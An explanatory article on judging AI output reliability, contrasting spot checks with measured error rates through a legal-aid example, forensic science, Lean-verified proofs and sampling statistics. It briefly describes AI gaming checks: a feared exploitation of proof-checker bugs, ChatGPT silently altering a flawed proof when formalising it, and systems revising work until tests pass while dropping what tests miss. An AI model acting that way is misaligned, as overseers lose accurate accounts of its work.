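# Trusting AI outputs: validating the process instead of checking answers

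## What is the difference between checking answers and validating a process?

People who use an AI system often cannot tell a right output from a wrong one without redoing the work. They either check particular answers or find out how often the system errs on that kind of work and decide whether the error rate is acceptable. These two methods support different conclusions, and people make a mistake when they treat a handful of correct answers as a measurement of the whole process.

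A hypothetical legal-aid office has an AI system summarise 10,000 case files a year, and its lawyers work from the summaries. In the first weeks, the staff compare 50 summaries with the original files, find no mistakes and stop checking. This is a spot check, which means checking a few of a system's outputs for correctness and relying on the rest. The situation is realistic. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in the New York courts, cites a 2025 survey in which 74 percent of legal aid professionals reported using AI. It also describes how a lawyer might try a tool on a few documents, find the results acceptable and rely on it from then on.

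Suppose a lawyer in the office picks up the AI's summary of a tenant's eviction file. She could rely on it because a colleague compared that summary with the file, or because somebody measured how often the AI makes errors on similar files and found the rate low enough for her purpose. No colleague made the comparison for 9,950 of the year's 10,000 summaries. Nobody set out to measure the error rate either, though colleagues found no errors in the 50 summaries they checked, which puts a loose upper limit on the rate.

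Carefully checking a summary shows only whether that summary is right. An error rate measured on a sample applies to all summaries of the same kind, but it doesn't identify the bad ones. Staff can compare summaries with their files for either purpose. To turn 50 such comparisons into a measurement, they would have to decide beforehand what counts as a mistake, choose files that resemble the year's work, determine the right answers without relying on the summaries, and count the mistakes.

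The nearest comparison is forensic science. Fingerprint and firearms examiners also give confident conclusions that judges and juries cannot check for themselves, and courts long accepted those conclusions case by case. Scientific reviewers eventually asked for measured error rates instead, and many of their terms also apply to the legal-aid office.

### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

Ground truth is the correct answer to a test item that the tester knows independently of the system being tested. A lawyer could establish it by reading a whole file and writing down what it contains before she opens the AI's summary. A colleague who reads the summary first and then looks through the file for confirmation has a weaker basis for judging it, because she expects to find what the summary mentions and has no prompt to look for anything else.

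The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose 2016 report set scientific criteria for forensic methods, pointed out that casework typically does not supply ground truth. An examiner who declares a fingerprint match in a real burglary case usually has no independent way of knowing who left the print, so even long experience of casework does not yield an error rate. The legal-aid office is better placed because it holds the files. A patient reader can find out what is in them, and the obstacle is the time this takes.

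A method-level error rate is how often a defined method gives wrong answers on a specified kind of case, measured against ground truth. The method includes the AI model's version, the instructions staff give it, and any later editing of its output. If the office rewrites the instructions, the old rate describes a method it no longer uses. The kind of case matters just as much, because a tool that does well on two-page letters may do badly on a 500-page scanned record.

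A single figure for wrong answers is usually too coarse. Take one yes-or-no question that every summary ought to answer: does the file contain a court deadline in the next 30 days? Suppose the office assembles 1,000 test files, works out the true answer for each, and then runs the AI on them. These numbers are invented:

| | File contains a deadline | File contains no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a deadline | 90 (correct) | 18 (false positives) |
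| AI reports no deadline | 10 (false negatives) | 882 (correct) |
| Total files | 100 | 900 |

A false positive is a case that the method labels "present" when the thing sought is absent. The false positive rate is the share of absent cases that the method mislabels, here 18 out of 900, or 2 percent. A false negative is a case that the method labels "absent" when the thing is present. The false negative rate is the share of present cases that the method mislabels, here 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. The overall error rate is 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8 percent.

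That overall figure makes the tool look better than it is. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, while a missed deadline can lose a client the case, and this tool misses one deadline in ten. The overall figure also depends on how many of the files contain deadlines. If half of them did, a tool with the same two error rates would err on 6 percent of the files. And a tool that always reported "no deadline" would have a false positive rate of zero and be useless. PCAST therefore asks for two measurements of any forensic method, its false positive rate and its sensitivity, which is the share of true matches that it finds.

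Williams objects that this kind of counting does not suit documents that an AI writes. Software that sorts a fixed pile of documents into relevant and irrelevant has a known denominator, but Williams argues that a generated document is one particular piece of writing, and that a verdict on it does not generalise to others. The objection is partly right, because two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a summary is good, which makes their verdicts poor ground truth. But the office can check every summary for narrower faults, such as a missing deadline or a sum that the file does not support, and count the failures over files of one kind. Williams's own list of what the legal system needs begins with failure rates for each task, which implies that failures in generated text can be counted.

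### Three meanings of "validating the process"

People use the phrase for at least three activities, and it is easy to run them together.

To measure how often the method errs, as in the table above, testers give it cases with known ground truth, record its answers and count the wrong ones. They do not need to know how it works. Forensic scientists call this a black-box study. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), such a study measures how accurate examiners' conclusions are without considering how they reached them, so education, experience, technology and procedure all count as one unit. PCAST says a method has foundational validity when empirical studies show that the same examiner tends to get the same result again, different examiners tend to agree, and their answers are accurate, all at measured levels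 that suit the intended use. For example, the office might tolerate a tool that misses one deadline in ten for sorting closed files for storage, but could not tolerate it for live cases.

Inspecting the reasoning is a different activity. Many AI systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. A lawyer might read that the system found a notice dated 3 March, took the reply period to be 14 days, and arrived at 17 March. If she can see that each step is right, she has a reason to accept the date without knowing any error rate. But that reason applies only to this one date, and it holds only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer and the system didn't overlook a later notice that changed the period.

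Of the three, offices are most familiar with confirming that people followed a procedure. Managers train the staff, issue a checklist and have a supervisor sign each summary. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguish *method conformance*, whether the analyst kept to the procedures that define the method, from *method performance*, how well the method's results tell one situation from another, such as two prints from the same finger and two prints from different fingers. They hold that a judgement of reliability needs both. Staff at the legal-aid office could complete every checklist for a tool that misses one deadline in ten. They could also upload only half of a client's file to a well-tested tool, and the tested error rate would then be a poor guide to the summary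 that comes back. PCAST similarly distinguishes foundational validity from "validity as applied", which means that someone reliably carried out a valid method in the case at hand.

This discussion is mainly about measuring accuracy. It also covers inspecting the reasoning and confirming that a procedure was followed, because these are possible substitutes for measurement. They are tempting because an office can do both right away, without assembling a test file. Williams argues that courts and bar associations already use procedure in place of evidence about error. PCAST rejected such substitutes for forensic comparison, stating that training, personal experience and professional practice cannot replace measured accuracy. It is less obvious that such a strict rule suits AI, since a user can sometimes check the answer directly, while a juror looking at two fingerprints cannot.

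### Why a plausible answer is weak evidence

A summary's fluency is weak evidence that it is correct. A feature of an answer is evidence of correctness only to the extent that right answers have it more often than wrong ones, and language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. The staff who stopped checking might still feel that reading summaries every day is a check, because they expect a bad summary to look bad.

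Errors can be very small. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give the example of a summary of sworn testimony that values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The transcript supports the amount but does not specify life insurance. A reader without the transcript has no reason to doubt the summary's description. Citations offer less protection than they seem to, because a model can cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should examine how each legal claim relates to its authority, because checking only that the authority exists would miss this error.

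A plausible summary can also reverse the outcome of a case. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI models on Korean court work, draws on a ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. The researchers prepared a false summary in which the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning, using ideas that come up in real disputes about capacity. One of the models accepted the summary when asked to judge it against the ruling.

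Experiments with people suggest the same. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning problems to 1,372 people over three experiments and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the assistant give either the right answer or what Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as a confident-sounding wrong one. In the first experiment, people with access to a correct assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, while those with access to a faulty one were 15 points less accurate. Using the assistant also raised people's confidence, even after errors. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants in a 359-person experiment followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

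The participants noticed something, but not much. The problems came from a test that invites a quick wrong answer, and the participants were not lawyers reading about their own clients, so the exact figures will not apply in a law office. Motivation helps. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42 percent of wrong advice, up from 20 percent, when they were paid a small bonus for correct answers and told at once whether they had been right. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, and a lawyer reading summaries gets no instant feedback.

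People may check dense or polished material even less well, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. However, the researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks, so they cannot tell how much of this shift came from density. In the 9,830 conversations behind Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), users of the company's Claude models were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context when Claude was producing a document, code or other finished work. Anthropic notes that they may have checked outside the conversation.

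Missing material is the harder problem for the legal-aid office. The lawyer can check a deadline that the summary mentions by looking for it in the file, but as Williams observes, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work that the tool was supposed to do. Another prepared summary in *TriBench-Ko* correctly reported that the mortgage contract was void but left out the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court and the evidence for its finding on capacity. A model accepted that one too. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score of the 13 models tested, scored 0.93 out of 1 on items that probed for invented material and 0.53 on items that probed for omissions. It had source material to compare against, unlike a lawyer who reads only the summary.

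## When is checking each answer enough?

The legal-aid office needs an error rate because nobody compares most of its summaries with the files. If staff could check every summary completely, with almost no effort or expense, they would throw out the wrong ones. A tool that failed half the time would waste some computing, but no lawyer would rely on a false summary, and measuring the tool's error rate would not make anyone more confident in the summaries that remained.

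This is the best argument against validating the process, and it is correct when such a check is possible. Few kinds of work allow one. Mathematics comes closest, and the AI results of autumn 2026 show how far answer-checking can go there.

### Computer-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that a reader of a machine-written proof has to trust the checker but can ignore the model's reasoning. Even if the model produced a thousand broken proofs first, the kernel rejected them and nobody relied on them.

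Until recently, the obstacle to checking proofs formally was labour. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The same month, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it in Lean took another 17.

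The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, is a clear example. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. They did not need to understand the argument or know how often Claude's proofs fail.

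They did need to check four things, set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

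Using several checkers guards against faults in the kernel, which is software too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. People had put great effort into validating the checkers, so nobody had to validate Claude. A reliable process was still needed, but for the much smaller system that checks the proofs rather than the one that writes them.

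### What the proof checker leaves to people

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", and the code compiles. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. This slip is fairly harmless because the false statement has no valid proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck.

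A faulty statement that is too easy to prove does more damage. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a January discussion on a Lean forum, users examined a public formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem. It gave the region that the fluid occupies a default value but did not fix it, so anyone could choose an empty region, where the equations hold trivially because there is no fluid. One participant, Mirek Olšák, exploited flaws of this kind to post a mock "solution" the same night.

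Sometimes the formal statement is sound but is not the advertised result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean verified the main result in these cases, but a reader who assumed so because the paper came with code would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of the 290.

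Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the researchers had Claude Code write the Lean and compared its statements with their original results themselves. The difference shrinks when the statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. In the Xena post, Buzzard wrote that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

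People may also want to check more than the theorem, such as whether a written proof of it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a short proof with a mistake in it and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the right answer is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the right factors in its Lean proof without mentioning the change. Lean accepted that proof, but the written one still contained the mistake.

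Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One written lemma bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean result needs five, which is a weaker claim. They do not say that the written lemma is false, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. A mathematician can therefore safely cite the theorem, but anyone who uses the four-derivative bound in other work is relying on a claim that was never checked in Lean.

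Even a perfect formal statement can differ from the question people had in mind, and a proof checker can't determine which of the two matters. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* notes that many experts imagine the problem without that force, so some might call the result a loophole.

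### Tests and other partial checks

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programmers come closest with automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests check every version of the program quickly and with little effort, but only on those inputs.

Suppose the legal-aid office asks an AI to write a small program that works out reply deadlines, and the program passes all 40 of its tests. It might get a date wrong when the period ends on a public holiday, if nobody wrote a test for that. It might also copy clients' names into an unprotected log, or be so tangled that the next programmer can't safely change it. An experienced reviewer would reject the program for any of these faults. If the tests are correct, every acceptable program passes them, so the share of programs that pass is an upper limit on the share that are acceptable.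 The tests alone can't show how far apart the two shares are.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the same sort of check for Lean statements. Its automatic detectors, which it compares to unit tests, look for common traps. In Lean, for example, 2 divided by 0 equals 0, and so does 2 minus 3 in the natural numbers, so a careless formula can mean something its author never intended. The detectors take little compute and give the same answer every time. But a statement can avoid every known trap and still fail to capture the mathematics its author had in mind, and the detectors cannot judge that.

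Partial checks become less informative when an AI works towards passing them. Bastounis and his co-authors describe how an AI usually turns a written proof into Lean by revising its attempt until the checker accepts it, then stopping. Nothing in that process rewards keeping the original argument, so the AI can replace it. Similarly, when an AI revises a program until the tests pass, anything the tests leave out, such as the holiday rule or the handling of clients' names, doesn't affect when it stops.

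### Errors of commission and omission

Errors of commission, as Williams calls them, are visible in the output. A reviewer can check a fabricated citation, a misquoted source or a misstated ruling against the record. Errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the tool missed or a material fact that it left out, leave no trace in the output. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore the appellate decisions that bind the court.

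A reviewer can confirm every line of a summary against the file and still miss an omission, because no line points to it. Asking the tool for more detail helps only a little. The office could require every summary to state whether there is a deadline in the next 30 days and, if so, to quote the page that contains it. A lawyer could then confirm a reported deadline in seconds, but would have to read the whole file to confirm that there isn't one. The quick check therefore catches false alarms but not missed deadlines, which are the errors that can lose a case.

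Computer-checked proofs have the same weakness, but it is confined to the formal statement. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, but it can accept a proof of a statement that is missing an assumption. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists missing or extra assumptions among the common ways in which a statement that passes Lean's checks differs from its intended meaning, and cites cases from attempts to formalise problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

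### How many errors do human reviewers catch?

When no complete check exists, institutions usually ask a person to review the output. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. That share is often lower than people expect, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

Without payment or feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants caught only about one wrong answer in five, even though everything they needed to spot the error was on the screen. A lawyer reading a summary that omits a fact has a harder task, because the summary doesn't contain the information needed to notice the omission.

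Williams points out that appropriate reliance on a tool involves two measurable rates: how often people accept its correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output. Researchers have measured such rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. For legal AI, Williams finds studies of how often particular tools fail, but none of how easily people can detect those failures.

Offices sometimes track the share of AI drafts that reviewers accept unchanged, but Williams warns that a high share may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Requiring review also doesn't ensure that people do it well. The law firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had written rules telling its lawyers to check for themselves whatever an AI tool produced, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations.

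A human reviewer is thus part of the method, and an error reaches the client only if both the tool and the reviewer let it through. The legal-aid office could estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, including omissions, in a batch of summaries and counting how many the reviewers find. But the office would then be measuring a process again, which reviewing each summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

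### Can a second AI do the checking?

Another AI model can check every summary against its file at little cost, and it does not get bored. It can also find real mistakes in difficult material. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and an expert had been reading for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

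That episode shows that AI checkers can be useful, but not how many errors they miss or how often they object to sound work. A checker's verdict is hard to use without some idea of both. Unlike Lean's kernel, a language model that approves a summary has not proved anything. It is also fallible, and its false positive and false negative rates can differ greatly between kinds of error, as the gap between invented material and omissions in the Korean court test showed.

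The two systems may also make the same mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an effort to build a Lean library for statistical learning theory in which three formal statements were wrong. An AI agent reviewed its own work several times without noticing. When it could not complete the proofs, it proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of them but did not question the statements. A person eventually showed that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples. Three cases do not establish an error rate, and nobody knows how many other errors both the agent and the people missed. But the example shows that the misunderstanding behind an error can persist during review, so repeated approval from one system can be worth little more than a single approval.

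A different company's model may do better, but this isn't guaranteed. Developers train many models on overlapping text, and both models would have to read the same smudged date on the same bad scan. The Lean community deals with this risk by using checkers written by different people in different languages, hoping they won't share a bug. An office that wants to rely on two language models should test them together on files where it knows the answers and count the errors that get past both, because testing each model alone would not show how often their mistakes coincide.

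### When answer-checking suffices

Checking answers can replace a measured error rate if the check covers everything that matters about the answer, doesn't share the weaknesses of the system that produced it, takes less work than doing the task, and is applied to every output. The Riemann proof met all four conditions for the claim that the hypothesis is true. The legal-aid office's check failed the last condition because it covered only 50 summaries, and staff relied on the other 9,950 without looking at them.

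In practice, the decision to check every answer tends to depend on how long checking takes. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which lawyers spend the time they save by using AI on checking its work, often leaving little net benefit. A lawyer who finds that verification takes too long can decline the task, do it without the tool, or do the full check anyway. She can also check what she can and accept some risk on the rest, or use the tool only for the parts of the task where its performance is known and she can verify the result.

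Splitting the task works well because one summary contains many claims, and the conditions apply to each claim separately. Ordinary search software can confirm that every passage a summary quotes really appears in the file. This check fully answers that narrow question, doesn't rely on the language model, takes a fraction of a second and can run on all 10,000 summaries, so the office doesn't need to know how often the tool misquotes. A spreadsheet can check totals of rent arrears in the same way, once somebody has entered the figures from the file. No similar check can catch a deadline that the summary leaves out, so the office must either read every file or find out how often the tool misses one.

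## How much does a run of correct spot checks show?

The legal-aid office's 50 clean checks are some evidence about the accuracy of the 9,950 unchecked summaries. A tool that got half its summaries wrong would almost certainly have made at least one error in the 50, while a tool that got one in a thousand wrong would probably have passed every check. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate. With only 50 checks the limit is loose, and it is looser still if the checks are less than ideal.

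### The zero-failure bound

Call the tool's error rate p. Suppose for now that the 50 summaries are a fair sample of the year's work, that errors occur independently of one another, and that a reviewer who compares a summary with its file always notices a mistake. The chance that one summary passes is then 1 − p, and the chance that n summaries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 checks, this gives:

| True error rate | Bad summaries in 10,000 | Chance that 50 checks find none |
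|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 61% |
| 2% | 200 | 36% |
| 5% | 500 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% |

A clean run is unremarkable if the tool produces 100 or 200 bad summaries a year, but very surprising if it produces 1,000. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at the error rate where the chance of a clean run falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 for the error rate p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 percent, which is about 580 bad summaries in 10,000. This is the upper 95 percent confidence limit, the highest error rate still compatible with the clean run at that level of confidence. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 50 checks can't show that it is.

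By the same equation, the office needs 299 clean checks to support an error rate below 1 percent, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 such requests, leaves an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the rate of harmful replies.

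For small error rates, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the office it gives 3/50, or 6 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. Cutting the limit to a tenth would take ten times as many clean checks. The rule applies only when the checks find no mistakes. If the staff had found one mistake in the 50, the limit would have been 9.1 percent.

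An organisation can use such a limit to decide whether to accept a tool, provided it sets the rule before testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that would accept a customer-support system for billing disputes only if the upper 95 percent limit on serious failures per conversation were below 2.5 percent. The threshold is hypothetical. Under the ideal assumptions above, 119 conversations without a serious failure would meet it.

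The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many runs of checks. If the tool's true error rate were 5.8 percent or more, at most 1 in 20 runs of 50 checks would come up clean. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular tool has an error rate below 5.8 percent. Finding that probability takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the staff believed before the checks. A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With that prior, the probability that the error rate exceeds x after n clean checks is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, and the office's 95 percent limit is 5.7 percent, almost the same as before.

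The Bayesian version also gives two probabilities that the office is more likely to ask about. The probability that the next summary is right is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 51/52, or 98 percent, so the 50 checks are quite good evidence about that summary. The probability that all 9,950 unchecked summaries are right is 51/10,001, or about half of one percent, so the checks are almost no evidence that the whole pile is free of errors.

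### Reviewers who miss errors, and errors that come in batches

If the reviewers catch only 60 percent of bad summaries, a check turns up an error with probability 0.6p. The clean run then limits 0.6p to 5.8 percent and p to 9.7 percent, or about 970 bad summaries in 10,000. Given how often people accept wrong answers from an AI, 60 percent may be too high, especially for omissions. If reviewers catch only one in five, the limit on p rises to 29 percent. If they never notice a certain kind of error, no number of clean checks limits how often it occurs.

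Extra checks reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they don't help reviewers catch the kinds of errors they miss. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, 299 clean checks would support an upper limit of 1.7 percent on the error rate, instead of 1 percent. The office would also need evidence for the 60 percent, such as a trial with planted errors, and that estimate would have its own margin of error.

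Errors may also come in batches. Suppose the staff checked five batches of ten summaries, each batch scanned on the same day. A badly adjusted scanner can spoil a whole day's files, so ten clean summaries from a good day are weak evidence about other days. Survey statisticians measure this clustering with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors within a batch are unrelated and 1 when the summaries in each batch are either all right or all wrong. They divide the number of checks by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size, to get the equivalent number of independent checks. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 50 checks are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If all nine are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 28 percent.

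Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation. A beta-binomial model is more careful because it lets the error rate vary from batch to batch. For the office, it gives a limit of about 19 percent, still more than three times the original 5.8 percent. If every batch were entirely good or entirely bad, the 50 checks would give only as much information as five independent ones, and the limit would be 45 percent.

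Published test results often leave out what a reader needs for this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts that drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95 percent interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But a user's risk depends on the rate per response, which nobody can work out because the card does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

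Forensic studies have the same difficulty. In a large fingerprint study published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a shared pool of 744, so many answers came from the same person or concerned the same pair. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reanalysed the results with a method that accounts for these connections. Their estimated error rates generally agreed with the original ones, but the ranges of uncertainty were much wider.

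### How to choose what to check

The office's staff checked whatever came through in the first weeks. Suppose those were all short files, and 3,000 of the year's 10,000 files are long scanned records. The tool could get all 3,000 of these wrong and still pass all 50 checks. Kaur states that a clean result puts an upper limit on the error rate only for the kind of item tested. Unless there is another reason to think the tested items resemble the rest, the result puts no upper limit on errors in use, and more checks of the same convenient kind don't help.

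Random sampling fixes this. The office numbers every summary in the pile and has a computer pick 50, giving each summary the same chance of selection. The chance that none of the 50 comes from a long scanned record is then less than one in 50 million. Because the computer picks individual summaries at random from the whole pile, the zero-failure bound holds for that pile however the errors cluster, including by batch. Random sampling doesn't correct for mistakes that reviewers overlook.

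The office can only sample summaries that already exist, so a random sample drawn in January can't include December's. It could check a few random summaries every week, which would spread the work and cover the whole year by the end. Until then, applying January's result to December's files requires a judgement about how similar the two months' files are.

An office may have good reason to check one kind of file more heavily. It can then use a stratified sample, which divides the pile into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each. Suppose the staff check 100 of the 7,000 short files and find one bad summary, then check 200 of the 3,000 long files and find 12. The error rates are 1 percent and 6 percent. To estimate the rate for the whole pile, they weight each rate by its group's share of the files, which gives 0.7 × 1 percent + 0.3 × 6 percent = 2.5 percent, or about 250 bad summaries.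 Dividing the 13 errors by the 300 checks would give 4.3 percent, which is too high because long files are overrepresented in the sample.

The separate rates are often more useful than the combined one, because the office could keep using the tool for short files and stop using it for long ones. The gap between kinds of work can be large. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2 percent on another. But each kind of work needs enough checks of its own. If only 15 of the 50 clean checks are on long files, the limit for long files is 18 percent, regardless of the results on short files.

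Testers who look for failures face a related problem. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which seeks out hard cases so that developers can fix what goes wrong, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a user will meet a failure. A long list of faults found in debug testing is little help in estimating that frequency. In a study of large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. A lawyer who tries the tool on her hardest files will learn a lot about how it fails, but she can't estimate the office's error rate from the results unless she knows how common such files are and weights them accordingly.

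### Very low error rates

Some systems need error rates far below 0.1 percent. For civil airliners, an often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone could not show that software was this reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t hours without failing and an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability. They used a Bayesian calculation to show that the program has a t/(t + s) probability of surviving another s hours, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of a thousand more. To give even odds on a billion clean hours, the observer would need to have seen the program run cleanly for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. The office's summaries follow the same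 pattern under the uniform prior, with 50 clean checks giving even odds that the next 51 will all be clean.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating from the improvement is also impractical, because the last bugs are so rare that finding them takes hundreds of thousands of years.

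They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives an input only once a month in real use, and testers can run one in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure. But the testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

The legal-aid office's AI tool could generate 30,000 summaries quickly, but somebody would have to read 30,000 files to check them. If each comparison takes an hour, the 299 checks for a 1 percent limit would take one person about eight working weeks, and the 2,995 checks for a 0.1 percent limit would take about a year and a half. A limit of one in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 checks and 15 years. Looking back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made far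 more testing feasible, and that the constraint was now whether anyone could trust the test equipment and the procedure that judges each answer.

The usual reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Suppose another legal-aid office has found no errors in 99 random checks of the same tool. The two offices can pool their results only if their files and instructions are similar, in which case their combined 149 clean checks lower the Bayesian limit to 2 percent. Littlewood and Strigini accepted prior evidence in principle but pointed out that engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar two programs, or two uses, are.

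They also found that most prior evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion should still put the chance that the next one fails at 1/12. Running several independently written versions of a program helps less than people hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. As with Lean, a mathematical proof covers only the formal description of a system. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them does, but they think the gain falls well short of what the most demanding uses require.

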